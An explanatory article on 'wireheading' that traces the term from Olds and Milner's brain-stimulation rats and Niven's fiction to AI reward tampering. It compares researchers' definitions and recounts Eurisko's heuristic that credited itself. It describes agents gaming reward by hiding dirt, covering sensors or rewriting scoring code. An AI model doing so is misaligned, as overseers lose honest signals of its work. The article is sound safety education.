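# "Wireheading": how a term from brain research and science fiction became a name for an AI failure

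## What does "wireheading" mean when said of a machine?

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is a failure in which a system takes control of the signal that tracks how well it is doing, instead of doing the work the signal was meant to encourage. The word first meant sending current into the brain's reward circuits through an implanted electrode. Laboratory rats in the 1950s would press a lever again and again to receive this current. The term reached AI by way of Larry Niven's science fiction. Machines don't have reward circuits, but many are given a number during training that goes up when they perform well. The worry is that for a capable enough machine, raising the number could be easier than doing the job.

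### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which this worry arises, scores what a system does. Nobody shows the system the right action, so it has to try things and see what scores well. Take a robot whose job is to keep an office clean, a simpler version of the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The robot is the agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Once a minute, its camera takes a picture, and a short program checks the picture for dirt and outputs a 1 if it finds none or a 0 if it finds some. The learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the robot's policy, the learned rule by which it picks its actions. Whatever the robot did before a 1 becomes more likely, and whatever it did before a 0 becomes less likely.

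Usually the algorithm works toward a high total, even at the cost of a low number in the next minute. Over an hour the total is

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₆₀,

where R₁ is the reward in the first minute, R₂ the reward in the second, and so on. So the robot can learn to put up with some zeros early if they lead to ones later, which is what cleaning amounts to. One of the simplest learning rules keeps an estimate of the total for each course of action. After every attempt it moves that estimate a fraction of the way toward what the attempt brought in:

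new estimate = old estimate + step × (total received − old estimate).

With a step of 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, a first hour of cleaning that earns 40 moves the estimate for cleaning to 4. A second such hour moves it to 7.6, and further hours carry it toward 40. The robot mostly does whatever has the highest estimate, and now and then tries something else, because otherwise it would never discover that something else pays better. (Large systems use neural networks in place of a list of estimates. Language models can go through a similar loop, in which the action is a piece of text and the score comes from a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model.)

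Now suppose the robot has four ways to spend its hour. The figures here are invented.

| What the robot does | Minutes before reward starts | Total reward in the hour | Clean office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Pushes the dirt behind a cabinet | 5 | 55 | No |
| Covers its camera with a rag | 1 | 59 | No |
| Rewrites the scoring program to put out 1,000 a minute | 30 | 30,000 | No |

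Cleaning comes last. Nothing in the arithmetic favours the row that the office manager would pick.

The totals are a poor guide to which trick a learner would find. Rewriting the program earns by far the most, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to try a trick by chance before learning can strengthen it, and it will knock a rag over its lens long before it types working code. A system that could read its own documentation and plan ahead would not have to rely on chance in this way.

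### The goal, the function, the signal and the policy

Much of the confusion about wireheading comes from running together four things that the robot example keeps apart.

The intended goal is what the designers wanted, a clean office. It is in their heads, perhaps also in a contract, and it includes much that nobody wrote down, such as not throwing away the papers or scratching the floor. The reward function is the program that checks the picture. It only approximates the intended goal, and different approximations go wrong in different ways. This robot earns its reward for seeing no messes. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make messes to clean.

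The reward signal is the 1 or 0 that reaches the learning algorithm. It normally matches the output of the reward function, so people often use the two terms interchangeably. But the signal travels through memory or a cable, and something could change it on the way without changing the reward function.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish the intended reward, R*(s), from the implemented reward that the agent receives, R̃(o). For the cleaning robot, s is the true state of the office and o is the observation, in this case the camera's picture. The intended reward depends on the state of the office, but the implemented reward depends only on the picture. Cleaning changes the picture by changing the office, while putting a rag over the lens changes the picture and leaves the dirt where it was.

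The trained policy's aim is harder to determine, because nobody writes it. After months of training, the robot might have a policy that aims for clean floors, dirt-free pictures, or the reward number itself. It might have only a set of habits, such as approaching brown patches and running the brush, that don't amount to any of these aims. As long as the robot can earn reward only by cleaning, all of these policies could behave alike and earn the same reward, so the designers could not tell them apart by watching the robot.

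Alex Turner thinks the bundle of habits is nearer the truth. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever inside the system recognises trash, seeks it out and puts it away, and that systems trained this way will not come to value the reward signal above all else. Other researchers disagree. The dispute matters because a robot whose policy only chases brown patches has no reason to change its own program, however much reward the change would bring.

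### Which of the robot's tricks count?

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning excludes the case in the last row of the table, because it treats the reward as part of the task, outside the agent and beyond its power to change at will. But a real robot needs physical parts to compute its reward. Amodei and colleagues note that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, requires a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent that can act widely enough on the world can in principle tamper with those too. They say this failure is often called "wireheading" and class it as a form of reward hacking, their wider term for getting high reward in ways that defeat the designers' intent.

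That makes rewriting the program a clear case of wireheading. Pushing dirt behind a cabinet seems just as clearly to be something else, since the robot has done nothing to its own machinery. A rag on the lens could count as either of two problems described in the same paper: imperfect perception, illustrated by a robot that closes its eyes, or wireheading, illustrated by an agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score.

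A chain runs from the dirt on the floor to the camera, then to the program, the number, and finally the learning algorithm. Writers on wireheading disagree about how far back along this chain the term applies.

Leo Gao defines the word most narrowly. In *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022), Gao uses it only for direct tampering with the reward signal as it goes into the learning algorithm, such as "setting the reward register". Gao treats changing the reward function and fooling its sensors as two separate failures. By this definition, no row of the table is wireheading. The robot would need a fifth trick, leaving the camera and the program alone and overwriting the number after the program has produced it.

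*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) goes one link further back. It applies "wireheading" to tampering with the reward program's source code or output, and uses a different name for tampering with the program's inputs, as the rag does.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, defines wireheading as taking control of the "reward signal and/or sensors", which includes the cleaning robot's use of the rag. In the demonstration, an agent moves around a grid where one square lets it alter its own sensors so that every reward it perceives becomes about 10¹⁶, the largest number the software can safely handle. The reward is part of what this agent perceives, so taking control of its sensors also gives it control of the reward signal. The two are separate in the cleaning robot, because its camera feeds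 the program and only the program feeds the learner.

Recent experimental work leans toward this wider use. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" for any manipulation of the measurement process, whether the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or with what is observed. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents "needs" that build up over time, rewarded them for relieving those needs, and added an action that resets the needs to zero. Metoyer calls taking this action wireheading, while noting that it changes only the reward function's input, not the function itself. When an agent repeatedly drops a key and picks it up because each pick-up relieves a need, Metoyer calls this "farming" instead, since the agent is acting through the world and not on its own reward channel.

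Stuart Armstrong's definition is the widest of these, and it may even take in some of the dirt behind the cabinet. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads when, instead of moving toward a goal, it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" that people rely on to gauge the goal and that stops gauging it as a result. The test case is a weather-controlling AI with the task of raising air pressure. Setting all the world's barometers to read high is wireheading. So is building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide is probably not, although it is a dreadful way to raise the pressure, because the AI has then changed the thing itself on the scale of the goal. Armstrong concedes that the domes could grow and merge until a single dome covered the planet, so that no sharp line exists. (A reader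 replied that no reasonably simple objective would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, in which case the murky middle may seldom come up.)

In the office example, clearing only the patch of floor in front of the camera resembles the small domes, while sweeping every crumb in the building under the carpets is closer to the carbon dioxide example.

| Usage | Hides the dirt | Covers the camera | Rewrites the program | Overwrites the number |
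|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei and colleagues | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| *AIXIjs* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Africa and Ting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Armstrong | Depends on scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Formal definitions do not settle the camera case. In Africa and Ting's mathematical version, an action counts as ordinary work if it affects the observation only through the state of the world. Whether covering the lens passes that test depends on whether the person building the model counts the rag as part of the state. If the rag counts, covering the lens passes, because the robot has only moved another object around the office.

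All of these usages also depend on the intended goal, which is a fact about people rather than the robot. Armstrong illustrates this with a case where the designers' true goal is the measurement itself, so there is no wireheading. Similarly, if the office manager only wanted a tidy photograph for a brochure, a robot that pushes the dirt out of frame has done its job.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different repairs. A second camera or a surprise inspection would deal with dirt behind a cabinet, because the fault there is a crude reward function. Neither helps much if the robot can write to the memory that holds its score. In that case, Africa and Ting argue, engineers have to build the system so that the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it.

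### Three senses of the word

Outside the technical papers, the word is used even more broadly. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* page, a glossary entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, first defines it as artificial stimulation of the brain, usually by electric current, to produce pleasure. It then adds a looser sense, in which wireheading is any way of getting "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things people value. This sense includes cocaine, cigarettes and gambling. If the idea is extended from feelings to scores, it also covers every row of the robot's table except the first.

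In the strict machine sense, which is narrower, an agent takes control of its reward signal. AISafety.info, an introductory site, compares this to reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter that determines how satisfied the agent is. The comparison is easy to grasp, but it reintroduces ideas from the brain sense of the word. The reward signal is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy. That description doesn't imply that the number is a form of satisfaction or that the agent is seeking it.

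Another use of the term is confusing because it applies the brain sense to humans in a discussion about machines. Both Alignment Forum and AISafety.info describe an AI with the simple goal of making humans happy, which then "wireheads" them, for instance by pumping them full of heroin. The AI pursues its goal far too literally, but it doesn't tamper with its own reward signal.

How good is the comparison between the robot and the rat? The answer depends partly on what animals and patients with electrodes in their brains actually did, and whether they enjoyed it. It also depends on how the word moved from Niven's stories into computer science, and whether its meaning changed along the way. Other questions concern the machine. Would an agent that planned perfectly for reward seize the signal, and would it then stay passive or fight to keep control of it? Where does wireheading stop and reward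 tampering or reward hacking begin? Does training on reward produce a system that wants reward, and has any AI system yet been caught seizing control of its own? Finally, did the image of a wire in the head help people see this failure, or did it make them think they already understood it?

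## What did the brain-stimulation experiments show?

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that animals will work to receive electric current in certain parts of the brain, an effect called brain stimulation reward. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes the discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". In 1953 Olds had recently arrived at McGill University in Montreal with a doctorate in psychology and almost no experience with brains. Milner, a graduate student there, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. They were aiming for the midbrain reticular formation, a region involved in sleep, but in Olds's first operation the electrode landed much too far forward.

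Olds tested the rat on a table top, using a hand-held switch to send a quarter-second of current into its brain. The rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock, according to Thompson's memoir of Olds for the National Academy of Sciences (1999). When Olds gave the shocks in a different place, the rat came to prefer that place. Physiologists had been stimulating these regions in cats for years without noticing anything like this. According to Norgren, they were looking for other things, such as seizures, while Olds had trained in experiments on learning and knew what learning looked like.

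To convince other psychologists, Olds and Milner used a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal can press a lever and the experimenter counts the presses. The laboratory didn't own one, so Milner built it. Each press sent current to the rat's brain. Olds described the first animal in a 1956 magazine article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. The rat pressed the lever about once every five seconds. After Olds cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

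Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported on 15 male rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. On each test day, a rat had three hours with the current on, then half an hour with it off. The figures below come from *Olds & Milner (1954)*, a set of revision notes by SimpleStudy.

| Electrode site | Rats | Responding, current on | Responding, current off |
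|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the percentages measure the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed the lever at least once, so a rat pressing twice a minute could score as high as one pressing without a break. The main evidence is the difference between pressing with the current on and with it off. The four septal rats pressed far more with it on. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate did the reverse, leaving the lever alone when it delivered current and pressing it when it didn't, as if the current were a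 punishment. One tegmentum rat pressed in 81% of intervals with no current at all, so frequent pressing alone doesn't prove that the current was rewarding.

### From reinforcement to pleasure

"Positive reinforcement" means that an animal does something more often when a certain consequence follows. Olds and Milner also defined their terms by behaviour, calling the stimulation "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself". Their definition doesn't cover how the current feels to the rat.

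But psychologists of the time did not distinguish reinforcement from pleasure. Norgren, a graduate student in Olds's laboratory in the 1960s, recalls that "reinforcement" was a synonym for "reward" and that "reward" meant pleasure. Olds titled his 1956 *Scientific American* article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain", and the public came to know the discovery by that phrase.

Olds also had a theoretical reason to talk about pleasure. Many psychologists then believed in drive reduction, the theory that a reward is simply relief from a need such as hunger or pain. If so, strong input to the brain should always be unpleasant. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports an early attempt to sample the rat brain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats sought more stimulation at 36 of the sites and avoided it at only 11. In an essay for a Caltech magazine, Olds added that American students and laboratory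 rats do things even though they have never known a need. Experiments with food also fit the theory badly. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs. In some studies, they pressed only if a sweet taste came with the delivery.

Olds considered another explanation, that a rat shut in a small box with a lever falls into a compulsion to press it. To test this, he made rats run a maze to reach the lever. On the first run of each day, the rats had not yet received any current that day, so faster first runs would show that they were heading for something they remembered. These runs averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days.

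Another apparatus had an electrified grid between two levers, each of which gave three stimulations before the rat had to cross to the other. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating did for food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. These experiments were a good measure of how hard a rat will work. Researchers inferred pleasure from the results, which was natural at the time because nobody had yet found a way to measure pleasure separately from willingness to work.

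### Did the rats starve?

Writers on AI often say that the rats pressed the lever until they starved, but leave out the conditions that made them starve. *Wireheading*, a 2012 student essay by Jessica Taylor, makes the claim without qualification and cites a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy.

One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control eating and other basic functions, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. How much a rat pressed depended heavily on where the electrode was. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access to the lever for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Olds interpreted this as genuine satiation, which he did not see in the rats with hypothalamic electrodes.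 But his longest continuous sessions lasted 48 hours, too short to show whether a rat would choose to starve.

In Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment, rats could get food only by pressing a lever during a short session each day. The experimenters then added a second lever, available in the same session, that delivered brain stimulation. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the session on the second lever that they did not eat enough to live. To eat, a rat had to give up time with the stimulation lever, and it could get neither food nor stimulation for the rest of the day.

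The result is different when food is always available. In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation* (1964), Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats round-the-clock access to stimulation, food and water. The rats pressed a great deal, but they also ate, slept and kept up their weight. An accurate version of the story is that some rats neglect food for stimulation when they must choose between the two during a short period each day.

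The current also did not act as a substitute that left the animal indifferent to food. Many of Olds's rats pressed faster when hungry, at least at some levels of current. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), David Margules and Olds found that every animal whose electrode made it start eating also stimulated itself at a high rate. These rats worked to turn on a current that made them eat, which contradicts the idea that reward is relief from hunger.

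### What the patients reported

Unlike rats, people can describe what the stimulation feels like. In 1950, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients, most of whom were severely mentally ill. Some of them described what sounds like plain pleasure. Taylor quotes a depressed woman who told the doctors, when she received septal stimulation, that they must be "hitting some goody place".

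In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two men who could stimulate several sites in their own brains by pressing different buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, favoured the button for the septal region. He said it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and he used it to keep himself awake. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated part of the thalamus, even though it irritated him. It made him feel close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing in the hope of recalling it fully, but he never did. Counting his presses, which is all researchers can do with a rat, would have wrongly suggested that he found this button the most pleasant.

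Heath's most famous patient is known as B-19. In 1972, Charles Moan and Heath reported that they had used septal stimulation to try to turn B-19, a homosexual man, heterosexual. B-19 pressed his button well over a thousand times in a three-hour session. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and he protested when the staff took the device away.

Press counts from the Tulane patients are less reliable than those from rats, because the patients knew what the doctors wanted. When Heath's group secretly turned off the current, one man kept pressing at the same rate, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. Although he had not eaten for seven hours, he only glanced repeatedly at a tray of food they put in front of him. He later said he had known he could stop to eat if he wished. Without that remark and the test with the current off, his behavior would look like the starving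 rat's.

The programme's ethics were bad even for the period. The historian Alan Baumeister, reviewing it in *The Tulane Electrical Brain Stimulation Program* (2000), judged the experiments "dubious and precarious by yesterday's standards". Heath operated on the brains of very ill people with little reason to expect it would help them. The condition he set out to treat in B-19 was not an illness. Heath's role also affects the evidence, because he recorded what the patients felt and was the person who most wanted the treatment to work.

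*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986), by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, describes a woman whose doctors had implanted a thalamic electrode to relieve chronic pain. She found that it could also produce erotic sensations, and in time she was stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, then soon demanded it back. The stimulation also caused intense thirst and, usually, underlying anxiety.

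### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach argue that many of the famous "pleasure electrodes" produced little pleasure. In *Pleasure Systems in the Brain* (2015) and earlier papers, they separate wanting, the drive to get something, from liking, the enjoyment of having it. The two usually go together but depend on partly different brain circuits. On this view, an electrode can trigger wanting without much liking, so each press mainly gives the person or animal a strong urge to press again.

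The case rests partly on a way of measuring liking in animals. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein used these reactions to study rats whose hypothalamic electrodes made them eat. If the current made food more enjoyable, the rats should have licked their lips more at the taste of sugar while the current was on. They didn't, and if anything they showed more distaste. The current made them eat food they liked no better than before. Conversely, rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger central to wanting, will starve even with food around them, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths.

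Berridge and Kringelbach interpret the human cases the same way. B-19 pressed eagerly and wanted to press more, but he mostly described arousal and desire, and the current alone never gave him an orgasm. Portenoy's patient could not give up her sessions, even though she felt anxious and thirsty during them.

That reading does not fit everything in the records. Heath and Moan wrote that B-19 once reached an "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" before they disconnected him. Anyone who discounts this as the experimenters' enthusiasm should also give less weight to the rest of their testimony, including the parts that favour Berridge and Kringelbach. Modern surgery provides better evidence. Michael Okun and colleagues, in *What's in a "Smile?"* (2004), reported that stimulation near the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region rich in dopamine, made a patient smile and feel euphoric during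 an operation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. So some electrodes do seem to produce pleasure in some people. But Berridge and Kringelbach have shown convincingly that one cannot tell from lever-pressing which ones do, so it remains unproven that Olds's rats felt pleasure.

### The electrode and the learning signal

Research on dopamine suggests how an animal could come to want something more and more without enjoying it more. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys while they received drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the neurons fire. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal level. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), showed that this pattern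 matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward that has just arrived is r. V(now) is the animal's estimate, before that moment, of how much reward lies ahead, and V(next) is its estimate afterwards. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive, and if they turn out worse, it is negative. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

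new V(now) = V(now) + step × δ

This rule closely resembles the one for the office robot, but it uses a running estimate instead of the final total. It also tends to settle. Suppose a light is always followed by juice worth 1 and then by nothing else. At first V for the light is 0, so δ is 1. With a step of 0.1, V rises to 0.1 and δ falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on toward zero. When the juice is fully expected, δ is zero and learning stops, however good the juice is.

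David Redish asked what would happen if a drug interfered with this process. Cocaine, for example, raises dopamine levels directly, whether or not the user expected the dose. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish added a term D for the drug's own contribution and a rule that the error can never fall below it:

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The "max" sets a floor, so no expectation is high enough to cancel D and the estimate never settles. If the drug only added D, the estimate would settle above the reward's actual value, because the expectation would eventually grow high enough to cancel the extra. The table uses a reward of 1, a step of 0.1 and an invented D of 0.5, again with nothing following the reward.

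| Estimated value after | Juice | Drug adds D, no floor | Redish's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 trials | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 trials | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

In the last column, the reward is still worth 1. With each dose, the user learns that the drug was better than expected, and their estimate of its value rises for as long as the doses continue.

Experimenters can test the model using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light alongside the tone, the rat learns almost nothing about the light. The rat already fully expects the food, so there is no error to learn from. The model predicts that if the reward is instead a drug that always produces an error, the rat will learn about the light anyway.

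Experiments with cocaine contradict Redish's 2004 model of addiction, in which the drug always produces a positive prediction error (δ) that learning cannot cancel. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues, in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus* (2007), found that a cue rats already associated with cocaine blocked learning about a second cue, just as it would with food. Katherine Marks and colleagues (2010) found that rats could also learn that a cocaine reward was smaller than expected, which should be impossible if δ is always positive. The results for nicotine were more mixed. In a 2014 study, Adam Jaffe and colleagues found that blocking failed in the rats that responded most strongly for the drug, as Redish's model predicts, but occurred in the others. The 2004 model is probably wrong as a general theory of addiction. By 2008 Redish and two co-authors were treating the uncancellable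 error as one of ten ways a decision system can go wrong.

Rewarding brain stimulation releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, as food does, though the current often acts on fibres that excite the dopamine neurons rather than on the neurons themselves. If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, which the learner uses to correct its predictions, the current could increase δ without supplying any reward r. The rat would then learn to value the lever as though each press had brought a pleasant surprise, even if nothing pleasant had happened.

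In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether an artificial burst of dopamine could act as a prediction error and cause learning. They used light instead of an electrode so that they could activate only dopamine neurons. In their blocking experiment, rats that had learned to expect sugar water after one cue were then given a second cue along with the first. The rats would normally learn nothing about the second cue, because they already expected the sugar water. But when the researchers activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

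It is less clear whether that error persists through months of lever-pressing. Paul Garris and colleagues reported in 1999 that current delivered by the experimenter released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but that the release mostly disappeared once trained rats pressed for the current themselves. Expectation may have cancelled the signal, as it does with juice, or the supply of dopamine may have run down. Olds's records offer weak evidence that the error fades. One of his rats, with an electrode below the septal region, pressed about 750 times an hour on each of 15 days. Other rats pressed several thousand times an hour, so this one could have pressed much faster if the lever had kept growing more valuable to it.

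## How did a word from science fiction become a term for an AI failure?

Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers" appeared in the science fiction magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969. Niven's collection *The Shape of Space* reprinted it that September as "Death by Ecstasy", the title it has had since. In Los Angeles in 2123, the manager of an apartment block opens the room of a tenant who has not answered the door in weeks and finds Owen Jennison, an asteroid miner, dead in an armchair and grinning. A cord runs from a wall socket to a small black cylinder on top of his head, and a hair-thin wire runs from the cylinder down into the "pleasure center" of his brain. He has starved to death with food a few steps away.

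"Pleasure center" was Olds's phrase. Niven minored in psychology while earning the mathematics degree he finished in 1962, according to the biography on AbeBooks' page for *Death by Ecstasy*, so he probably came across the rat experiments as a student.

In the story, the electrical stimulation that the rat got by pressing a lever is sold to consumers. Licensed dealers sell an operation and a "droud", the transformer that feeds current to the wire, and the people who use it are called "current addicts". Electricity is cheap, so a dealer sees each customer only once and, unlike a drug dealer, can't raise the price later. Gil Hamilton, the detective who narrates, believes that nobody becomes addicted gradually, because customers decide all at once and pay for the surgery before they have felt anything. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* takes this as the rule of Niven's world, where current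 addicts have only themselves to blame.

But Hamilton is wrong about this. While spying on a dealer, Hamilton sees the dealer give a customer a free sample with a device that needs no wire. Her face fills with joy. When the dealer switches the device off, she is stunned for a moment, then starts scrabbling in her purse. She can still choose whether to buy, but she makes that choice after the current has already affected her.

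Organ traffickers wired Jennison by force because he was collecting evidence against them, and they made the murder look like suicide. They altered his droud to deliver about ten times the usual current and cut the cord so short that he could not reach the kitchen without unplugging himself. A police inspector in the story says that an ordinary addict takes the droud out as often as he puts it in, and that the current would not stop him from pulling the plug. At least in this first story, then, current addicts do not usually die as Jennison did. He starved because his killers made him choose between current and food. Routtenberg and Lindy had given rats much the same choice four years earlier, though Niven may not have known it.

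The story treats wanting and liking as the same thing, as most people did in 1969. Hamilton imagines Jennison's last month as the highest physical pleasure a man can reach. But the chief trafficker says his gang tried unplugging Jennison to make him talk, and it didn't work because he could think only of getting the droud back.

### Later wires

In *Ringworld* (1970), Niven introduced a device that needs no surgery. An alien named Nessus carries a "tasp", which stimulates the pleasure centre of somebody else's brain from a distance, and he uses it to keep a dangerous crewmate in line. Because it lets one creature train another, the tasp resembles the reward signal in reinforcement learning more than anything else in Niven's fiction does. It is also nearly the opposite of what AI researchers now call wireheading, because the creature that gets the reward has no control over it.

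Louis Wu, the hero of *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), has become addicted to electrical brain stimulation since the first book. An alien kidnaps him and expects to control him through his supply of current, but Wu quits. He is the only addict in the series known to have recovered. By this point Niven had made the habit far deadlier than it was in 1969. Most users die of self-neglect, so many that the habit affects human evolution by weeding out people who can't resist it.

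Spider Robinson's "God Is an Iron", published in the magazine *Omni* in May 1979, opens with a scene like Niven's, except that the victim is still alive. A burglar breaks into an apartment and finds a woman named Karen, who has chosen to die by running continuous current through the wire in her brain. He unplugs her and nurses her back to health. Robinson reused the story as the second chapter of *Mindkiller* (1982), a novel whose villain can produce the same ecstasy in people from a distance and so enslave them.

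Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972) came closer to the later AI problem than Niven's or Robinson's fiction did. Surgeons implant forty electrodes in the brain of a man named Harry Benson to stop his seizures. The stimulation is pleasurable, and Benson's brain starts producing more seizures to get more of it. The treatment ends up rewarding the seizures it was meant to reduce, the same fault as in the robot that makes messes to clean. Niven's addicts aren't cheating at a task in this way, because the current they receive isn't meant to encourage anything.

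### Who coined "wirehead"?

The word "wirehead" does not appear in the text of "The Organleggers" in *The Shape of Space*, although Niven is usually said to have coined it in that story. The characters talk about current addicts, drouds and an "ecstasy plug", and more than once they mention somebody putting a wire in Jennison's head. If the magazine version did contain "wirehead", somebody removed it within nine months, which seems unlikely for such a useful piece of slang.

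In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, one reader checked a later reprint of the story and also found only "current addiction". But the reader did find "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", Niven's next story about Gil Hamilton. According to Inventaire's page on *The Defenseless Dead*, it was first published in 1973, in the anthology *Ten Tomorrows*. If the reader is right, the word was in print seven years before *The Ringworld Engineers*, where another participant believed Niven had first used it.

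That still would not prove that Niven invented the word. According to Inventaire, the philosopher Stephen Clark traced "corpsicle", a word for a frozen body, to the same story, "The Defenseless Dead", when Frederik Pohl had used it years earlier. "Wirehead" was also easy to invent, because English already had "pothead" and "acidhead" for drug users. One participant in the discussion also remembered "buttonheads" from F. Paul Wilson's novels.

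Another participant claimed from memory that William Burroughs had used "wirehead" in *Naked Lunch* in 1959, but had no time to look for the page. A second reader, who owned the book in Spanish, could not recall any such thing. The confusion probably comes from a passage on cocaine in which Burroughs compares the drug's effect to electricity in the brain, suggests that a current could produce the same effect, and remarks that a thinking machine could feel this kind of pleasure. Burroughs therefore had the idea ten years before "The Organleggers". Cordwainer Smith had it too, in a story published in April 1959 that a third participant mentions. Both were writing soon after Olds's article had made the rats famous, and each could have thought of it without the other or Niven.

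On this evidence, Niven popularized the idea of the electrical addict in 1969, and the name had appeared in his stories by 1973. It is still unclear whether he coined the name or got it from someone else.

Among computer people, the word also had a meaning unrelated to reward. The *wirehead* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of hacker slang, defines a wirehead as a hardware hacker, especially one who works on communications hardware, or as an expert in local networks. According to the entry, this sense probably came from the science fiction slang. FOLDOC's *wirehead* entry repeats the definition and is dated February 1995, so a programmer of the time could easily have taken the word to mean a hardware specialist. Bruce Sterling's stories of the 1980s used it differently, for people who link their minds to machines.

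### The idea in AI before the word

Douglas Lenat ran into the problem when "wireheading" was still a science fiction term. His program Eurisko, which he described in a 1983 paper, looked for new concepts in mathematics, chip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb, to find things worth investigating. Each heuristic had a number called its Worth, and those with a high Worth got more chances to run. When Eurisko made a valuable discovery, it raised the Worth of the heuristics it had recorded as contributing. Heuristics could also write new heuristics and change old ones.

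One of these new heuristics soon had almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see why it rated so highly. When they watched it closely, they found that after another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, it added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Worth corresponds to the reward signal in the office robot example. The heuristic falsified the record from which Worth was computed, much as the robot falsifies its camera's input by covering the lens with a rag. It did not overwrite the number or change the rule for computing it. Unlike the robot, the heuristic could not foresee anything or aim at a high Worth. Eurisko generated many rules, and its scoring happened to favour one that did nothing except credit itself.

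Lenat found the fault hard to repair because heuristics that could change Eurisko's code could also change any safeguard written in that code. He eventually put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it. More than forty years later, Africa and Ting recommended much the same thing.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, reached the same worry by thinking about people. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he considers why people know so little about how their own minds work, and suggests that they may be better off for it. If we could control our own pleasure systems, we could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, "and that would be the end of everything." Minsky doesn't have a wire or addiction in mind, but he adds the idea of a mind that understands its own machinery well enough to change it from inside, without the surgeon that Niven's addicts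 need.

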